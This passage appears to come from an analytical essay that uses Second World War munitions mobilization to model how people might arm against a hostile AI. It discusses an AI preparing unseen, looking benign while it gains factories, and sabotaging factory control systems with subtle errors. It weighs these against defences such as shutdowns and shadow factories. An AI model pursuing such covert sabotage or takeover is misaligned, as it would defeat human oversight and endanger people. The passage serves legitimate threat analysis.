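A defender arming at the American rate from January 1941 would have had more than five times as many munitions after two years as after one. Germany made $6 billion of munitions in 1941 and $8.5 billion in 1942, so total American output since the start of 1941 was behind Germany's after one year but well ahead after two. The United States produced over four times as much in 1942 as in 1941 because it had already built factories and trained workers.

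The United States was unusually rich, had idle workers in 1940 and lay beyond the reach of enemy bombers. Britain, which began rearming earlier and had less room to grow, raised its munitions output only from $3.5 billion in 1940 to $9 billion in 1942. The dollar value of munitions is also a better measure of tanks and aircraft than of defences against hacking or disease, which people facing an AI might need more.

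### Mobilizing against an AI

People can use only the time left after they have recognized a threat and agreed what to do:

usable warning = the AI's preparation time − time to recognize it − time to agree.

If an AI needs 24 months to prepare, and governments take 12 months to recognize the danger and another nine to agree on a response, they have three months left to arm. In the series that starts in January 1941, this would reduce the defender's output from $24.5 billion to $1.1 billion.

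Governments have been slow to respond even to openly hostile states. Britain began rearming in 1935, but until March 1938 its government insisted that rearmament should not interfere with normal trade. In 1938 Britain spent 7 per cent of its national income on defence, while Germany spent 17 per cent. An AI whose robots were cutting prices and curing diseases would look much less threatening than Hitler did. A visible attack could end the hesitation, as Pearl Harbor did in the United States, but society could then mobilize only if enough of the economy had survived.

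States would also need to trust one another, and some might prefer a separate deal with the AI. Harrison notes that when Germany and the Soviet Union signed their pact in 1939, each thought it had gained more time than the other.

Mobilization also requires factories and networks that the AI has not compromised. An AI inside a factory's control system could introduce small errors that make shells fail inspection or work only some of the time. Engineers might spend months looking for an ordinary fault. They could disconnect the machines and run them by hand, but they would lose output and might no longer have enough people who know how. The Soviet evacuation suggests people can do a great deal without central instructions. But modern factories depend on software to order parts from thousands of suppliers, so local initiative might not achieve much.

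An AI that already ran production could also increase output quickly. It would not need eighteen months to settle disputes between agencies, and it could pass what one machine learned to all the others. It would still need machine tools, materials and time to test new products. The ventilator example supports Kokotajlo's view that car factories could soon switch to making robots, if the robot is already a proven product and its parts are plentiful. Ford's wartime bomber plant at Willow Run shows how slow a surge can be. Construction began in the spring of 1941, the plant had made only a few dozen bombers by the end of 1942, and it did not reach one an hour until 1944.

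In a long contest, the side whose production grows faster gains from delay. American munitions output grew 28-fold between 1940 and 1944, doubling about every ten months. Suppose people start with 100 times as much military production as the AI and keep doubling it at that rate. The AI catches up in about five and a half years if its output doubles every five months, and in about 17 months if it doubles every two. If its output doubles no faster than human output, it never catches up. The AI's doubling times are invented, and the human rate is optimistic over such a long period because American output rose by only a tenth between 1943 and 1944, after the country had converted most of the industry it could spare.

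| Assumption | Side that delay favours |
|---|---|
| People recognize the threat, and the AI still depends on their factories and power stations | People, who can arm or cut off its supplies |
| Nobody recognizes the threat, and people keep giving the AI more robots and factories | The AI |
| Governments recognize the threat but race to automate before their rivals | Probably the AI, which gains more authority from each of them |
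| The AI runs its own industry and expands it faster than people can arm | The AI |
| The AI runs its own industry but expands it more slowly than people can arm | People |
| More trustworthy AIs of similar ability will soon appear | Probably people, if those AIs help them |

People may not need to mobilize at all while an AI still depends on a few data centres that governments can reach. Existing police and armed forces could shut it down, and waiting to build more weapons would waste the opportunity. New production matters more if the AI has copied itself widely or built defences.

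Governments can also prepare without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Before the Second World War, Britain paid for "shadow factories", extra plants that civilian manufacturers could use to make aircraft if war came. The equivalent today might include spare transformers, air filters, manual controls for power stations, and machine tools that work offline. These would also help after an ordinary cyberattack or pandemic. Governments would have to buy most of them before the emergency, since new factories deliver so little in their first three months.
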